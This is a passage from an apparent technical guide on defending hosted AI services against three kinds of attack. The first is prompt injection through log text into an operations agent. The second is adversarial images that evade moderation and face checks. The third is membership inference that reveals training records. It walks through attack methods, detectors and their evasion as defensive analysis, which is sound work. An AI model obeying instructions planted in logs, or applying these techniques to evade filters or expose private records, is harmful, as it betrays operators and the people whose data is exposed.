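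An attacker can still do harm through permitted addresses. If the agent may install software from a public package library, an attacker can publish a harmful package there. Stolen data can also leave through a permitted service, such as a storage bucket that outsiders can read. Network rules don't stop a command that deletes the company's own data through the normal cloud interface, so preventing that requires tight permissions.

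### Keeping log text from choosing the action

The limits above reduce the damage a hijacked agent can do. A more ambitious approach is to build the agent so that outside text cannot determine which actions it takes. Shah cites 2025 work by Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev on design patterns intended to give provable protection.

One way to do this is to divide the job between two models and a piece of ordinary software. In the ticket seller's case, it could work as follows:

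1. The engineer asks the agent to find the service that is breaking the checkout page and restart it.
2. A planning model sees this request but never the logs. It writes a short program: fetch the last hour of checkout logs, identify the failing service, restart that service.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the logs.
4. A second model reads the logs. It has no tools, and the software accepts only one answer from it, a name from the company's list of services.
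5. The software marks this name as coming from untrusted text. Its rules allow such a value to select a service for a restart, but never to supply a command, an account name or an outside address.
6. The software restarts the service. If the rules forbid a step, it stops and asks the engineer.

Even if an instruction in the log to widen an account's permissions completely fools the reading model, the permissions don't change, because the program has no step that changes them and the model can't add one. At worst, the attacker can make the program restart the wrong service.

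This design is closer to a parameterised database query than a prompt template is. The program's structure is fixed before any outside text arrives, and ordinary software keeps it fixed. This guarantee covers only the choice of actions. The reading model can still return a false answer, so the engineer should not treat its diagnosis as reliable.

The design makes the agent less useful, and it affects debugging more than most tasks because an engineer often does not know what to do next until they have read the log. The planning model can prepare branches for familiar faults, such as a full disk or an expired certificate, but an unfamiliar fault may require reading an error message and thinking of a new response. If the reading model passes its free-text findings back to the planning model, they can include the attacker's words, which removes the protection.

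Someone also has to write the rules. Rules that are too loose let an attacker choose a harmful value within a permitted step, while rules that are too strict make the agent keep stopping for approval. The second model also adds cost and delay. The ticket seller might reasonably use this design for automatic overnight repairs of known faults, and a read-only agent working with an engineer for everything else.

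### What customers can buy and what they have to set

Cloud providers sell much of the machinery for these limits, but the customer has to configure it.

| Limit | What a supplier offers | What the customer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The cloud's permission system | Give the agent its own account and choose what it may read or change |
| Checks on tool use | Guardrail checks at Amazon's AgentCore gateway; Microsoft Foundry's preview check of tool responses | Turn them on, and send every tool call through them |
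| Approval of actions | Auto mode in Anthropic's products | Decide which actions need a person, and build the approval step into its own agents |
| Blocked outbound addresses | The cloud's network rules | List the addresses that the agent needs |
| Separate planning and reading | Models and software to build it with | Choose the answer formats and write the rules for untrusted values |

The permission system and the network rules predate language models, and they are the most dependable entries in the table because they do not depend on detecting whether a piece of text is an attack. They are also easy to weaken by accident. If the ticket seller's developer runs the agent under an administrator's account to get it working quickly, the permission system will allow everything the administrator may do, including a command that came from a failed booking.

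Customers should test the finished agent with its real permissions. AWS advises running both harmless and malicious test cases after every configuration change or release, and keeping the results for comparison. For this agent, the malicious cases should include instructions inside complete log entries, since Shah's filters failed on that format. The harmless cases should include old incident reports that describe repairs staff have already made, to check that the agent does not repeat the repairs.

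## Image recognition services and adversarial images

Cloud providers also host models that label photographs, screen them for banned content and compare faces. An online second-hand marketplace might use an image recognition service such as Google Cloud Vision or Amazon Rekognition to check every listing photo for weapons. A seller could slightly alter a photo of a pistol so that the model labels it as a drill, while buyers still see a pistol. The seller doesn't have the model's weights and may learn only whether the photo passed.

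### How an attacker works from answers alone

An attacker can send images to the hosted model, record its labels, and use them to train a substitute model. Because they have the substitute's weights, they can calculate which small changes to an image will mislead it. Many of these changes also mislead the hosted model, because models that do the same task tend to divide images into classes in similar ways.

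Alternatively, the attacker can submit many slightly different versions of one image to the hosted model to estimate which changes affect its output. Each answer reveals little, but with thousands of them the attacker can approximate what someone with the model's weights could calculate directly.

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues tried the substitute method on models hosted by Amazon, Google and MetaMind, an online deep learning service. They used only the labels, even where a service also returned probabilities.

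| Hosted model | Queries used to train the substitute | Altered images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 800 | 96.19% |
| Google | 800 | 88.94% |
| MetaMind | About 6,400 | 84.24% |

The researchers had trained all three models through their own accounts, on images of handwritten digits. The models read 92% to 95% of unaltered digits correctly. The attack altered pixels by up to 30% of their full range, so a person could see the changes but still read the digit. The experiment showed that keeping the weights secret does not protect a model, but it did not test the companies' ready-made services for labelling photographs.

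In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested the estimation method on a classifier of ordinary photographs that they ran themselves. An attack succeeded only if the classifier gave the specific wrong label the researchers had picked.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Cost at $2.40 per 1,000 queries | Time at 10 queries per second |
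|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 | 19 minutes |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 | 83 minutes |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 | 3 days |

Clarifai, an image recognition company, charged that price for its nudity filter at the time. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) lists that speed as the default limit for paying users of Microsoft's Azure Face service.

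Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, which labelled their altered photo of skiers as "dog" with a score of 91%. They reported only this one demonstration, with no query count or success rate, so the figures in the table do not apply to Google's service.

Later researchers did measure success rates on commercial services. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), the attack changed Google Cloud Vision's top label for 91 of 100 photos, using an average of 2.9 queries per photo. This was an easier task because any wrong label counted. *S4ST* (2024) reports targeted attacks on the labelling services of Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu. Images prepared on one public model succeeded 69.6% of the time on average, and those prepared on several succeeded 91.7% of the time.

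### Hiding scores and limiting queries

Hiding scores greatly increases the number of queries the estimation method needs. In the 2018 experiment, an attacker who saw only labels needed about 230 times as many queries as one who saw all the scores. Hiding scores did not stop Papernot's attack, which used only labels to train substitute models, and it does little against adversarial images prepared on public models.

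Honest customers would lose useful information if the cloud provider removed scores. The marketplace might publish photos with a very low weapon score, reject those with a very high one, and send the rest to a moderator. With labels alone, it couldn't identify the uncertain cases. But the marketplace can keep the scores to itself and tell sellers only whether a photo passed. Honest sellers lose almost nothing, and an attacker who attempts membership inference also learns less.

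Even if the marketplace hides scores from sellers, a seller can open their own account with the cloud provider, practise on the same ready-made model with full scores, and upload only the finished image to the marketplace. Hiding scores is more useful if the marketplace has trained a custom model that outsiders can reach only through its website.

Rate limits have the same weakness. Azure Face's free tier allowed 20 queries a minute, according to *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*. At that rate, 11,550 queries would take almost ten hours and 2.7 million would take 94 days. Amazon Rekognition's limits for functions such as face detection were 25 to 100 queries per second, depending on the region, and would do little to slow an attack.

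Google Cloud limits its product search feature to 1,800 queries a minute per project, regardless of which applications or IP addresses send them. An attacker with several projects could therefore exceed this limit by spreading queries across them. Legitimate customers with heavy traffic may also reach the limit, but they can request a higher Vision quota and explain why they need it.

The marketplace can add its own limit, such as ten rejected photos per seller per day, which few honest sellers would notice. This limit would stop a seller who needs thousands of attempts, but not one who needs three.

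### Detecting near-identical queries

An attacker who estimates the effect of small changes has to submit many almost identical images. The cloud provider can look for such a series even if every image in it looks harmless. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed an early detector of this kind, and Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, developed a faster one. Blacklight works as follows:

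1. It rounds the pixel values to coarse steps, which removes very small changes.
2. It writes the image as one long row of numbers and takes every run of, say, 20 neighbouring numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,053 such runs.
3. It converts each run to a hash, a code that nobody can feasibly convert back. A secret value goes into the calculation, so an attacker cannot predict the codes.
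4. It sorts the hashes by number and keeps the top 50 as the image's fingerprint.
5. It compares the fingerprint with those of earlier queries and flags the image if it shares more than 25 hashes with any of them.

In symbols, Blacklight flags image x if, for some earlier image y,

|S(x) ∩ S(y)| > T,

where S(x) is the set of 50 hashes for x and T is the threshold of 25. A small change to a photo affects only some of the runs, so most of the fingerprint stays the same. Two unrelated photos share almost no hashes.

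Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image classifiers. It detected every attack, usually within seven queries, although the slowest to be detected took up to 48. It flagged fewer than 0.1% of harmless images. The fingerprints of a million images take up about 2 gigabytes, so storage is not a serious problem.

The cloud provider's response to a detection matters as much as the detection. If the provider bans the account, an attacker can continue from another one, and a false alarm locks out an honest customer. Li and colleagues preferred to reject each flagged query. This works only if the detector catches most of an attacker's queries. The 2019 detector caught fewer than 2% of them, and persistent attackers still succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. When Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 attempts. An attacker could wait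 for the system to clear its stored fingerprints and try again, but with a daily reset the fastest such attack would have taken about three years.

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues later found, in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), that adapting attacks to evade Blacklight and similar detectors could raise the attacks' success rates from almost 0% to almost 100%. Blacklight also failed to detect the attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026).

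The false positive rate is also less reassuring than it looks, because the harmless images were mostly unrelated to one another. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that Blacklight flagged harmless series of similar images, such as successive stills from a camera. The marketplace would have this problem every day. Sellers take several photos of the same chair from nearly the same angle, and two sellers of the same kettle may both upload the manufacturer's picture, which would produce identical fingerprints.

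Raising the threshold reduces such false alarms but lets more attacks through. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper limits on the detection rates that a broad class of these systems can achieve. Detectors can improve this trade-off by using information beyond similarity. The 2026 detector adds a second stage that filters out harmless series of similar queries, and it raised no false alarms in its developers' tests. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes a detector that links related queries into a graph. Its tests included attacks adapted to evade detection, and any such system should be tested against attacks of this kind before a cloud provider relies on it.

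The marketplace could run a detector on its own uploads, but that would miss a seller who tests adversarial images through a separate cloud account. Only the cloud provider can compare queries across customers. Neither would see an attack that someone prepared on public models.

### Preprocessing and adversarial training

Preprocessing changes an image before the model classifies it, to try to destroy the attacker's alterations. The simplest versions shrink, blur or compress the image. A more elaborate version, purification, uses a generative model to reconstruct a clean picture. A customer can easily add preprocessing because it happens before the photo reaches the cloud provider. But shrinking or blurring can remove details that the marketplace needs, such as the small print that distinguishes a replica from a real pistol, and purification adds delay and computing costs.

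The evidence for preprocessing is weak. The attack in *GreedyPixel* (2025) matched or outperformed rival attacks against several defences, including purification, and also produced successful adversarial images on Google Cloud Vision and Amazon Rekognition. Papernot and colleagues explain that some defences may look stronger than they are because they hide which changes would mislead the model without removing the weakness. An attacker can then find those changes on a substitute model that lacks the defence.

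Attackers may not need careful calculation. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) evaluates simple image transformations against the moderation services of OpenAI, Amazon and Google. According to its subtitle, these transformations "break" modern AI moderation. The marketplace can easily run a similar test by rotating, cropping and recolouring photos it has already rejected and sending them through its own check.

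Adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data, addresses the weakness in the model itself. Papernot and colleagues tested it on digit classifiers that they trained on their own machines:

| Largest change in training | Largest change in the attack | Attacks that succeeded using a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of the pixel range | 30% | 38.5% |
| 15% | 40% | 71.3% |
| 30% | 30% | 1.3% |
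| 30% | 40% | 10.3% |

The defence worked well against changes no larger than those used in training, but less well against larger ones. A model developer therefore has to guess how large an attacker's changes will be. Training against larger changes also takes more computing power if the developer has to generate new altered images throughout training, and it may make the model less accurate on honest users' ordinary photos.

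A customer cannot apply adversarial training to a ready-made hosted model, and a service for training custom models may not support it properly. Google's service could not generate new adversarial images at each step of training, so Papernot and colleagues added a large batch of them at intervals. The resulting model misclassified 100% of adversarial digits, but a customer who tested it only on ordinary digits would have missed this, because that error rate was 8.75%, about the same as before.

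Image safety filters also need adversarial training. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes a test of Llama Guard 3 Vision, a Meta filter with public weights. Small changes to images raised the share of harmful content it misclassified from 21% to 70%. Meta recommended adversarial training before deployment, although the filter is meant to work as a ready-made safeguard.

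### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee. The service makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight version of the guarantee. The label stays the same for any change to the image smaller than

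R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B is the probability for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

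For example, if σ = 0.5, p_A = 90% and p_B = 10%, then R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. Stronger noise raises σ but also makes the picture harder to recognise, which brings p_A and p_B closer together.

Cohen and colleagues built a classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For 49% of test images, the label was correct and guaranteed not to change if the image was altered by less than 0.5. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of 0.5 would move each value by only about a third of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Ilyas and colleagues allowed each value to move by up to 5% of its range, which can produce a total change of about 26 on the images their classifier used.

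The guarantee also covers only whether the label is stable, not whether it is correct. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) applies the same calculation to altered images that a smoothed classifier already gets wrong, to measure how robust the wrong label is. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes several extensions, such as guarantees for changes of other shapes, and a series of negative results.

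A customer could add smoothing to a hosted model because the method needs only the model's labels. Checking one listing by sending 1,000 noisy copies of its photo would cost the marketplace $2.40. The hosted model would also have to classify noisy images well, and the marketplace cannot retrain it to do so. The cloud provider could retrain it, but honest users would still get slower, more expensive and probably less accurate answers in exchange for protection against very small changes to an image.

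### Liveness checks in face verification

The marketplace might also ask new sellers for a selfie to compare with the photo on their identity card. For this, Amazon and Microsoft offer liveness checks, which estimate whether a real person is in front of the camera. Google Cloud's *Detect faces* states that Cloud Vision finds faces but does not support recognising specific individuals.

A liveness check stops attackers from uploading an altered file as the selfie, which is one easy way to submit an adversarial image. In Amazon's check, the user moves their face into an oval on the screen and holds still while coloured lights flash. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Face Liveness* explains that the service returns a score from 0 to 100 and the customer chooses the threshold. AWS suggests 50 or 60 for printed photos, masks and some false video feeds, and 80 or 90 for sophisticated deepfakes. A higher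 threshold rejects more honest users, especially outdoors, where sunlight makes the coloured lights harder to detect.

The testing laboratory iBeta tried 900 simpler attacks on Amazon's check, such as printed photos and videos on laptops, and 750 harder ones, such as silicone masks. The check rejected all of them at a threshold of 50 and accepted all 550 attempts by genuine users. Even with no misses in 750 attempts, the true miss rate could still be up to 0.5%. Microsoft says its check meets the same two levels of the standard, and iBeta (2025) retested it that spring on an iPhone 14 Pro Max.

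None of this shows how well either service resists images with carefully altered pixels. Neither Amazon's document nor Microsoft's *Shared responsibility for Face liveness detection* discusses such images. Amazon's document mentions adversarial inputs only in a glossary definition and attributes the service's robustness to techniques such as large, varied training datasets.

The gap matters because a liveness check does not test whether two faces match. Researchers have designed printed patches that a person can wear to mislead face recognition. The wearer is still a live person, so they could correctly pass the liveness check and still mislead the face comparison. The photo of the identity card may also be an ordinary upload, which the liveness check does not protect. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026), a study of photos altered to avoid face recognition, found that the alterations prevented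 a match on Amazon Rekognition at most 74% of the time. Such a photo might help a banned seller register again under a new name.

Both companies leave much of the work to the customer. According to AWS's *Face Liveness Shared Responsibility Model*, Amazon authenticates the calls to its service, but the marketplace has to link each check to the right seller and secure the device that sends the video. If the device isn't secure, an attacker could feed in a recording instead of using the camera. AWS also recommends other checks, such as one-time passcodes. Customers can choose a version without the flashing lights, which saves users several seconds but is less accurate.

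Microsoft recommends its mobile version over its web version, because browsers are more vulnerable to some attacks and the mobile version can detect tampering with the app. Microsoft also comes closest to documenting a form of query-pattern detection. *Abuse monitoring in Face liveness detection* explains that the customer assigns each user a temporary identifier, which stops working if Microsoft detects too many failures under it. Microsoft advises the customer to have a person review the case before issuing a new identifier, since an honest seller with a poor camera may also fail repeatedly. This arrangement is sensible because Microsoft can recognise signs of an attack, but only the marketplace can tell which attempts came from the same person.

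### Hosted models that read images and text

Microsoft will retire Azure's Image Analysis interface on 25 September 2028, and some customers may replace it with a general model that reads both images and text. The marketplace could use such a model to describe each photo and check whether the item breaks its rules. This is more flexible than a fixed list of labels, but these models are also vulnerable to adversarial images.

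*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), cited in *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), reports in its title a success rate of over 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Attackers prepare adversarial images on public models, as in the earlier attacks on labelling services, usually to make the hosted model describe something from a different picture. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples in which the browser versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude models all described an altered photo of a panda as a dog.

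Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), the attack succeeded 69.2% of the time against Claude 4.6 and 76.5% against Claude 4.7. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% across five models (three versions of GPT-5.6, plus Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash). The strongest earlier attack averaged 45.2% against the same models, so a model that resists an earlier attack well may still do badly against a newer one.

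These percentages depend heavily on what counts as success. Researchers score how similar the model's description is to the picture they wanted it to see, and count any score above a threshold as a success. With a strict threshold of 0.9, the best attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) succeeded only 3% to 15% of the time. Extra reasoning did not reliably protect the models. The attack's success rate rose from 12.1% to 15.0% when Claude Opus 4.6 used its thinking mode, but fell from 3.8% to 3.3% when GPT-5.4 used extra reasoning.

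Neither threshold quite fits the marketplace. A seller only needs the model not to mention a pistol. That may be easier than the strict figures suggest, because the model doesn't also have to describe a drill convincingly. The marketplace would have to measure this with its own rules and photos.

A second model from another company would add only limited protection, because the same altered image can mislead several models. The marketplace can get more independent evidence from outside the photo by comparing the listing's text and price with the supposed item and looking at the seller's history. It can also have a person check new sellers' listings in categories where weapons often turn up, since a moderator who looks at the altered photo will still see a pistol.

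## Membership inference against models that return only answers

Membership inference uses a hosted model's ordinary answers to work out whether a particular record was in its training data, whereas adversarial images make the model give wrong answers. For example, a hospital might train a model on the records of its addiction clinic and let outside doctors query it. An employer who knows some of a worker's medical details could submit them and conclude from the answer that the worker was a patient at the clinic.

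### Shadow models

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, attacked models that they had trained on Google's and Amazon's cloud services. How much more confident a model is about its training records varies from model to model, so the attacker first practises on imitations:

1. The attacker collects records that resemble the target's training data.
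2. They train several "shadow models" on the same cloud service, each on some of these records, and keep the rest aside.
3. They query the shadow models with both kinds of record. Since they know which records each model trained on, they can label every set of confidence scores "in" or "out".
4. They train a classifier to tell the two labels apart.
5. They submit the record they care about to the target model and run its scores through the classifier.

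The main test used 10,000 shoppers' purchase histories, which the target models sorted into 100 shopping styles. Half of the records in the test were members of the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack found almost all the members. When it labeled a record a member, it was right a median of 94% of the time across the shopping styles for Google's model, and 74% for Amazon's in its default configuration.

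An attacker can infer membership fairly well without any real shopping data. Shokri and colleagues generated artificial records by altering random ones until the target model classified them confidently, which took about 156 queries per record. About 90% of the records this attack flagged were members, but it found only about half of the members.

These figures would be worse for the attacker outside the laboratory. Based on the published rates, the version with real data wrongly flagged about 7% of non-members of Google's model. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, about one flag in eight would be right. The employer is better placed because they ask about a single person and may already have a suspicion.

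The attack worked best on models that had overfitted, meaning that they did much better on their training records than on new ones. These results are for models trained on Google's service:

| Task | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Share of the attack's flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, 2 styles | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Purchases, 10 styles | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
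| Purchases, 50 styles | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| Purchases, 100 styles | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Hospital stays, 100 procedures | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Census records, 2 income groups | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |

One of the Amazon models overfitted more than Google's but leaked less, so leakage depends on the type of model as well as on overfitting. Customers had little control over either. Google's service had no settings, Amazon's had a few, and neither company told customers what kind of model it had built. Shokri and colleagues argued that a cloud provider that chooses the model should take leakage into account and warn the customer about it.

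### Withholding or rounding the scores

The obvious defence is to return less information. Shokri and colleagues tried this on models they ran themselves and compared it with regularisation, a change to training that discourages a model from fitting its training records too closely.

| Defence | Attack accuracy, purchases | Attack accuracy, hospital stays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 83% |
| Return only the three highest scores | 92% | 83% |
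| Round the scores to one decimal place | 89% | 81% |
| Return only the label | 66% | 73% |
| Moderate regularisation, all scores returned | 77% | 66% |

Rounding had almost no effect on the attack. Returning only the label helped much more, without reducing the model's accuracy. Moderate regularisation also helped, and it raised the purchase model's accuracy on new records from 66% to 72%. Stronger regularisation reduced the attack's accuracy on the hospital model to 52%, close to guessing, but cut the model's own accuracy from 55% to 35%.

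Labels looked safe partly because nobody had yet attacked them properly. The crudest attack on labels submits a record once and calls it a member if the model classifies it correctly. With equal numbers of members and non-members, its accuracy is

1/2 + (accuracy on training records − accuracy on new records) / 2.

For Google's model with 100 shopping styles, that comes to about 67% from a single query.

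*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) shows how to recover most of what confidence scores would have revealed. The attacker submits many slightly altered copies of a record and counts how often the label changes. A model's label for a training record tends to withstand larger changes than its label for a new record, so a stable label suggests membership. For a shopper's history, the attacker flips a few entries between "bought" and "not bought" in each copy.

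| Data | One label | Full scores | Labels of up to 10,000 altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| Hospital stays | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Locations visited | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% |
| Census records | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% |

The same attack defeats defences that disguise the scores. MemGuard, for example, changes the scores to mislead the attacker but never changes the label. It reduced the accuracy of the attack that uses scores to 50% on all four datasets, but had no effect on the attack that uses only labels.

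Attacks on image models needed only about 2,500 queries per record, rather than ten thousand, at a cost of roughly 25 cents. Choquette-Choo and colleagues doubt that query limits would help, since an attacker can spread the queries over several accounts.

These percentages should be interpreted cautiously for two reasons. The researchers deliberately used small training sets on which models overfit badly, to match earlier work. Also, an attack can be right 87% of the time on an even mixture of members and non-members while misidentifying too many non-members to be useful. According to *OSLO* (2024), which proposes an attack that needs fewer queries, the earlier attacks on labels found relatively few members when the attacker allowed few false positives. The hospital should still withhold scores that its doctors don't need, because doing so costs nothing and makes attacks harder. But a badly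 overfitted model will still reveal who was in its training data through its labels.

### Recovering a signal from generated text

A language model has no short list of labels. At each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If an attacker can see these probabilities, they can measure how well the model predicts a given text x of L tokens:

LL(x) = (1/L) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_L | all earlier tokens)].

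A log-probability closer to zero means that the text was more predictable to the model, which is weak evidence that the model trained on it. Many commercial interfaces return only the generated text, without probabilities. Two attacks published in 2026 estimate these probabilities by repeatedly asking the model for the same word.

The first is SimMIA, from *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026). The attacker gives the model the start of the text and asks for the next word ten times. A second, much smaller model measures how close each reply is in meaning to the true next word, so "opened" gets most of the credit when the true word is "reopened". The attacker then adds the true word to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

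Common phrases are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen the text, so SimMIA needs a comparison. It repeats the procedure with several texts in front that the model has not trained on. This disturbs the predictions more for members than for non-members. If s is the average closeness for word i, and P is the added material, the score is

SimMIA(x) = −(1/L) × Σ s(word i | P and the earlier words) / s(word i | the earlier words).

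A higher score points to membership. A passage of 32 words takes about 31 × 10 × 2 = 620 requests.

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, use similar samples but turn them into an estimate of LL(x). They also add a third round of questions, preceded by texts they believe the model trained on, for a total of about 930 requests. The difference between the two kinds of introductory text separates members from non-members better than either kind does alone.

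Both papers report the AUC (area under the curve). The curve plots the share of members an attack finds against the share of non-members it wrongly flags, as the attacker loosens the threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Hosted model | SimMIA: AUC | SimMIA: members found at 5% false positives | Word-level estimation: AUC | Word-level estimation: members found at 5% false positives |
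|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.867 | 51.3% | 0.663 | 22.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 29.2% | 0.782 | 36.5% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.757 | 21.2% | 0.910 | 67.3% |

The second column for each attack matters more than the AUC. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (Baidoo and Diboo, 2026) points out that an attack with a high AUC may produce mostly false alarms when the training data are a tiny fraction of everything an attacker might ask about.

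The results are also unstable. When Niu and colleagues ran SimMIA on Claude, they got an AUC of 0.605, far below the 0.867 Yi and Li had reported for the same attack on the same model. Each test used ten samples per word and fewer than 240 short passages to save money, which may explain part of the difference but probably not all of it.

The attacker also needs some idea in advance of which texts were in the training data. Niu and colleagues put seven presumed members and seven presumed non-members before each question. When they swapped three texts from each group on a model with public weights, the AUC fell from 0.848 to 0.487, slightly worse than guessing. Using invented texts instead gave an AUC of 0.753.

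Hiding token probabilities makes the attack harder. In Yi and Li's test of GPT-4.1 mini, whose interface can return them, SimMIA scored 0.853 from text alone and 0.937 with the probabilities. A cloud provider that hides them removes part of the signal, but this harms honest developers about as much as hiding an image model's scores does.

### Whether the pretraining tests measure membership

The test passages behind the table came from Wikipedia. The presumed members described events from 2015 and 2016, and the non-members described events from March to September 2025, too late for the models to have trained on them. Choosing passages by date is understandable because the companies do not publish their training data, but it means the two groups differ in more than membership. A model trained on newspapers from 2016 will predict the words of an article about 2016 fairly well, even if that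 article was never in its training data.

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed how serious this problem can be. It trained a simple word-counting classifier on an earlier set of Wikipedia passages sorted by date. The classifier never queried the language model, so it could not have learned anything about what the model had memorised. According to *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), it found 94.7% of the "members" at a false positive rate of 5%, far more than the best attack proposed for that test. *SoK*, a 2024 review of membership inference by Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, examined six datasets and found strong differences of this kind in all of them.

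Wang and colleagues built a cleaner test using language models whose developers had published the training data and its order. The developers had shuffled the texts, so those used shortly before a given point in training differ only by chance from those used afterwards. Wang and colleagues took a copy of the model saved at that point and treated the earlier texts as members and the later ones as non-members. Word-counting classifiers scored 0.505 or less on this split, which confirmed that the texts themselves did not reveal which were members.

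They then ran six published attacks on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using information that a hosted model might not reveal. The AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly better than guessing. The six did not include SimMIA or word-level estimation, but those methods try to use samples to reconstruct the kind of signal that these attacks had direct access to.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) offers two explanations for such weak results. A large model is typically trained on each text about once, among an enormous number of others, so no single text affects it much. The line between members and non-members is also blurry. If a paragraph from a press release appears on 400 websites and the training data included 399 of them, the copy on the last site counts as a non-member even though the model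 was trained on the same words.

These results don't show that pretrained models are safe. The models in the clean test were small by current standards, and larger ones may memorise more. In earlier tests, some kinds of text, such as program code, leaked more than others. Wang and colleagues mention a much stronger attack that succeeds on pretrained models, but it requires pretraining many comparison models, which hardly anyone could afford. The 2026 figures for Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 probably reflect the period each model's training data covers, and perhaps some membership, in unknown proportions.

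### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning is a better opportunity for an attacker. A customer's dataset may contain a few thousand records, and training may use each one many times. The records are also more likely to be private.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pop Quiz Attack*, test whether a fine-tuned model can answer questions about a record. GPT-4 turns the record into four multiple-choice questions. For a patient record, one question might be which hospital treated the person. If the fine-tuned model gets at least two right, the attacker concludes that the record was in its training data.

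The researchers avoided the problem with the Wikipedia tests. They collected records published after the models' original training data ended: articles on computer security, descriptions of manga series, film and television listings, and synthetic patient records. They then fine-tuned each model on half of a collection and kept the other half as non-members, so both halves came from the same source.

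The attack had an average AUC of 0.873 across six models. Against GPT-4o, fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service, it averaged 0.950 on three collections and reached 0.985 on the manga descriptions. GPT-4o could not be tested on the patient records because OpenAI's rules prohibited fine-tuning on such sensitive data. The attack averaged 0.815 on those records across the models that could be tested.

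Two of their defences need no change to the model:

| Protection | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.873 |
| An instruction, added to each question, not to mention or allude to specific examples | 0.753 |
| A filter that has GPT-4 reword each question | 0.731 |

Both helped, but an attacker still did much better than chance. The filter apparently works because the model is more likely to produce a fact when the question resembles the wording it trained on. A customer that rewords every question would also pay for a second model and risk changing the meaning of honest users' questions.

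These numbers probably overstate the risk for a careful customer. The four models with public weights trained for 100 or 200 passes through the data, far more than most customers would use, though OpenAI's service chose its own settings for the two GPT models. The rule of two correct answers is also loose. The attacker would wrongly flag 26% of the records that the model knows nothing about, because a model that guesses among four options gets at least two of four questions right that often. Requiring four correct answers would cut that to 0.4% but would miss more members.

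*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that is more precise but needs more information. The attacker must see how well both the fine-tuned model and the original model predict each token of the record. The attack compares the two models over short stretches of text and counts how many stretches suggest membership, because a few unusual words can distort an average over the whole record. Across eleven datasets, it had an average AUC of 0.839 and found 14.6% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 5.2% for the best earlier attack.

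Some software for running language models can return these numbers for any text in the prompt. A hospital that exposes a fine-tuned model to outsiders should make sure this option is off.

### What differential privacy guarantees

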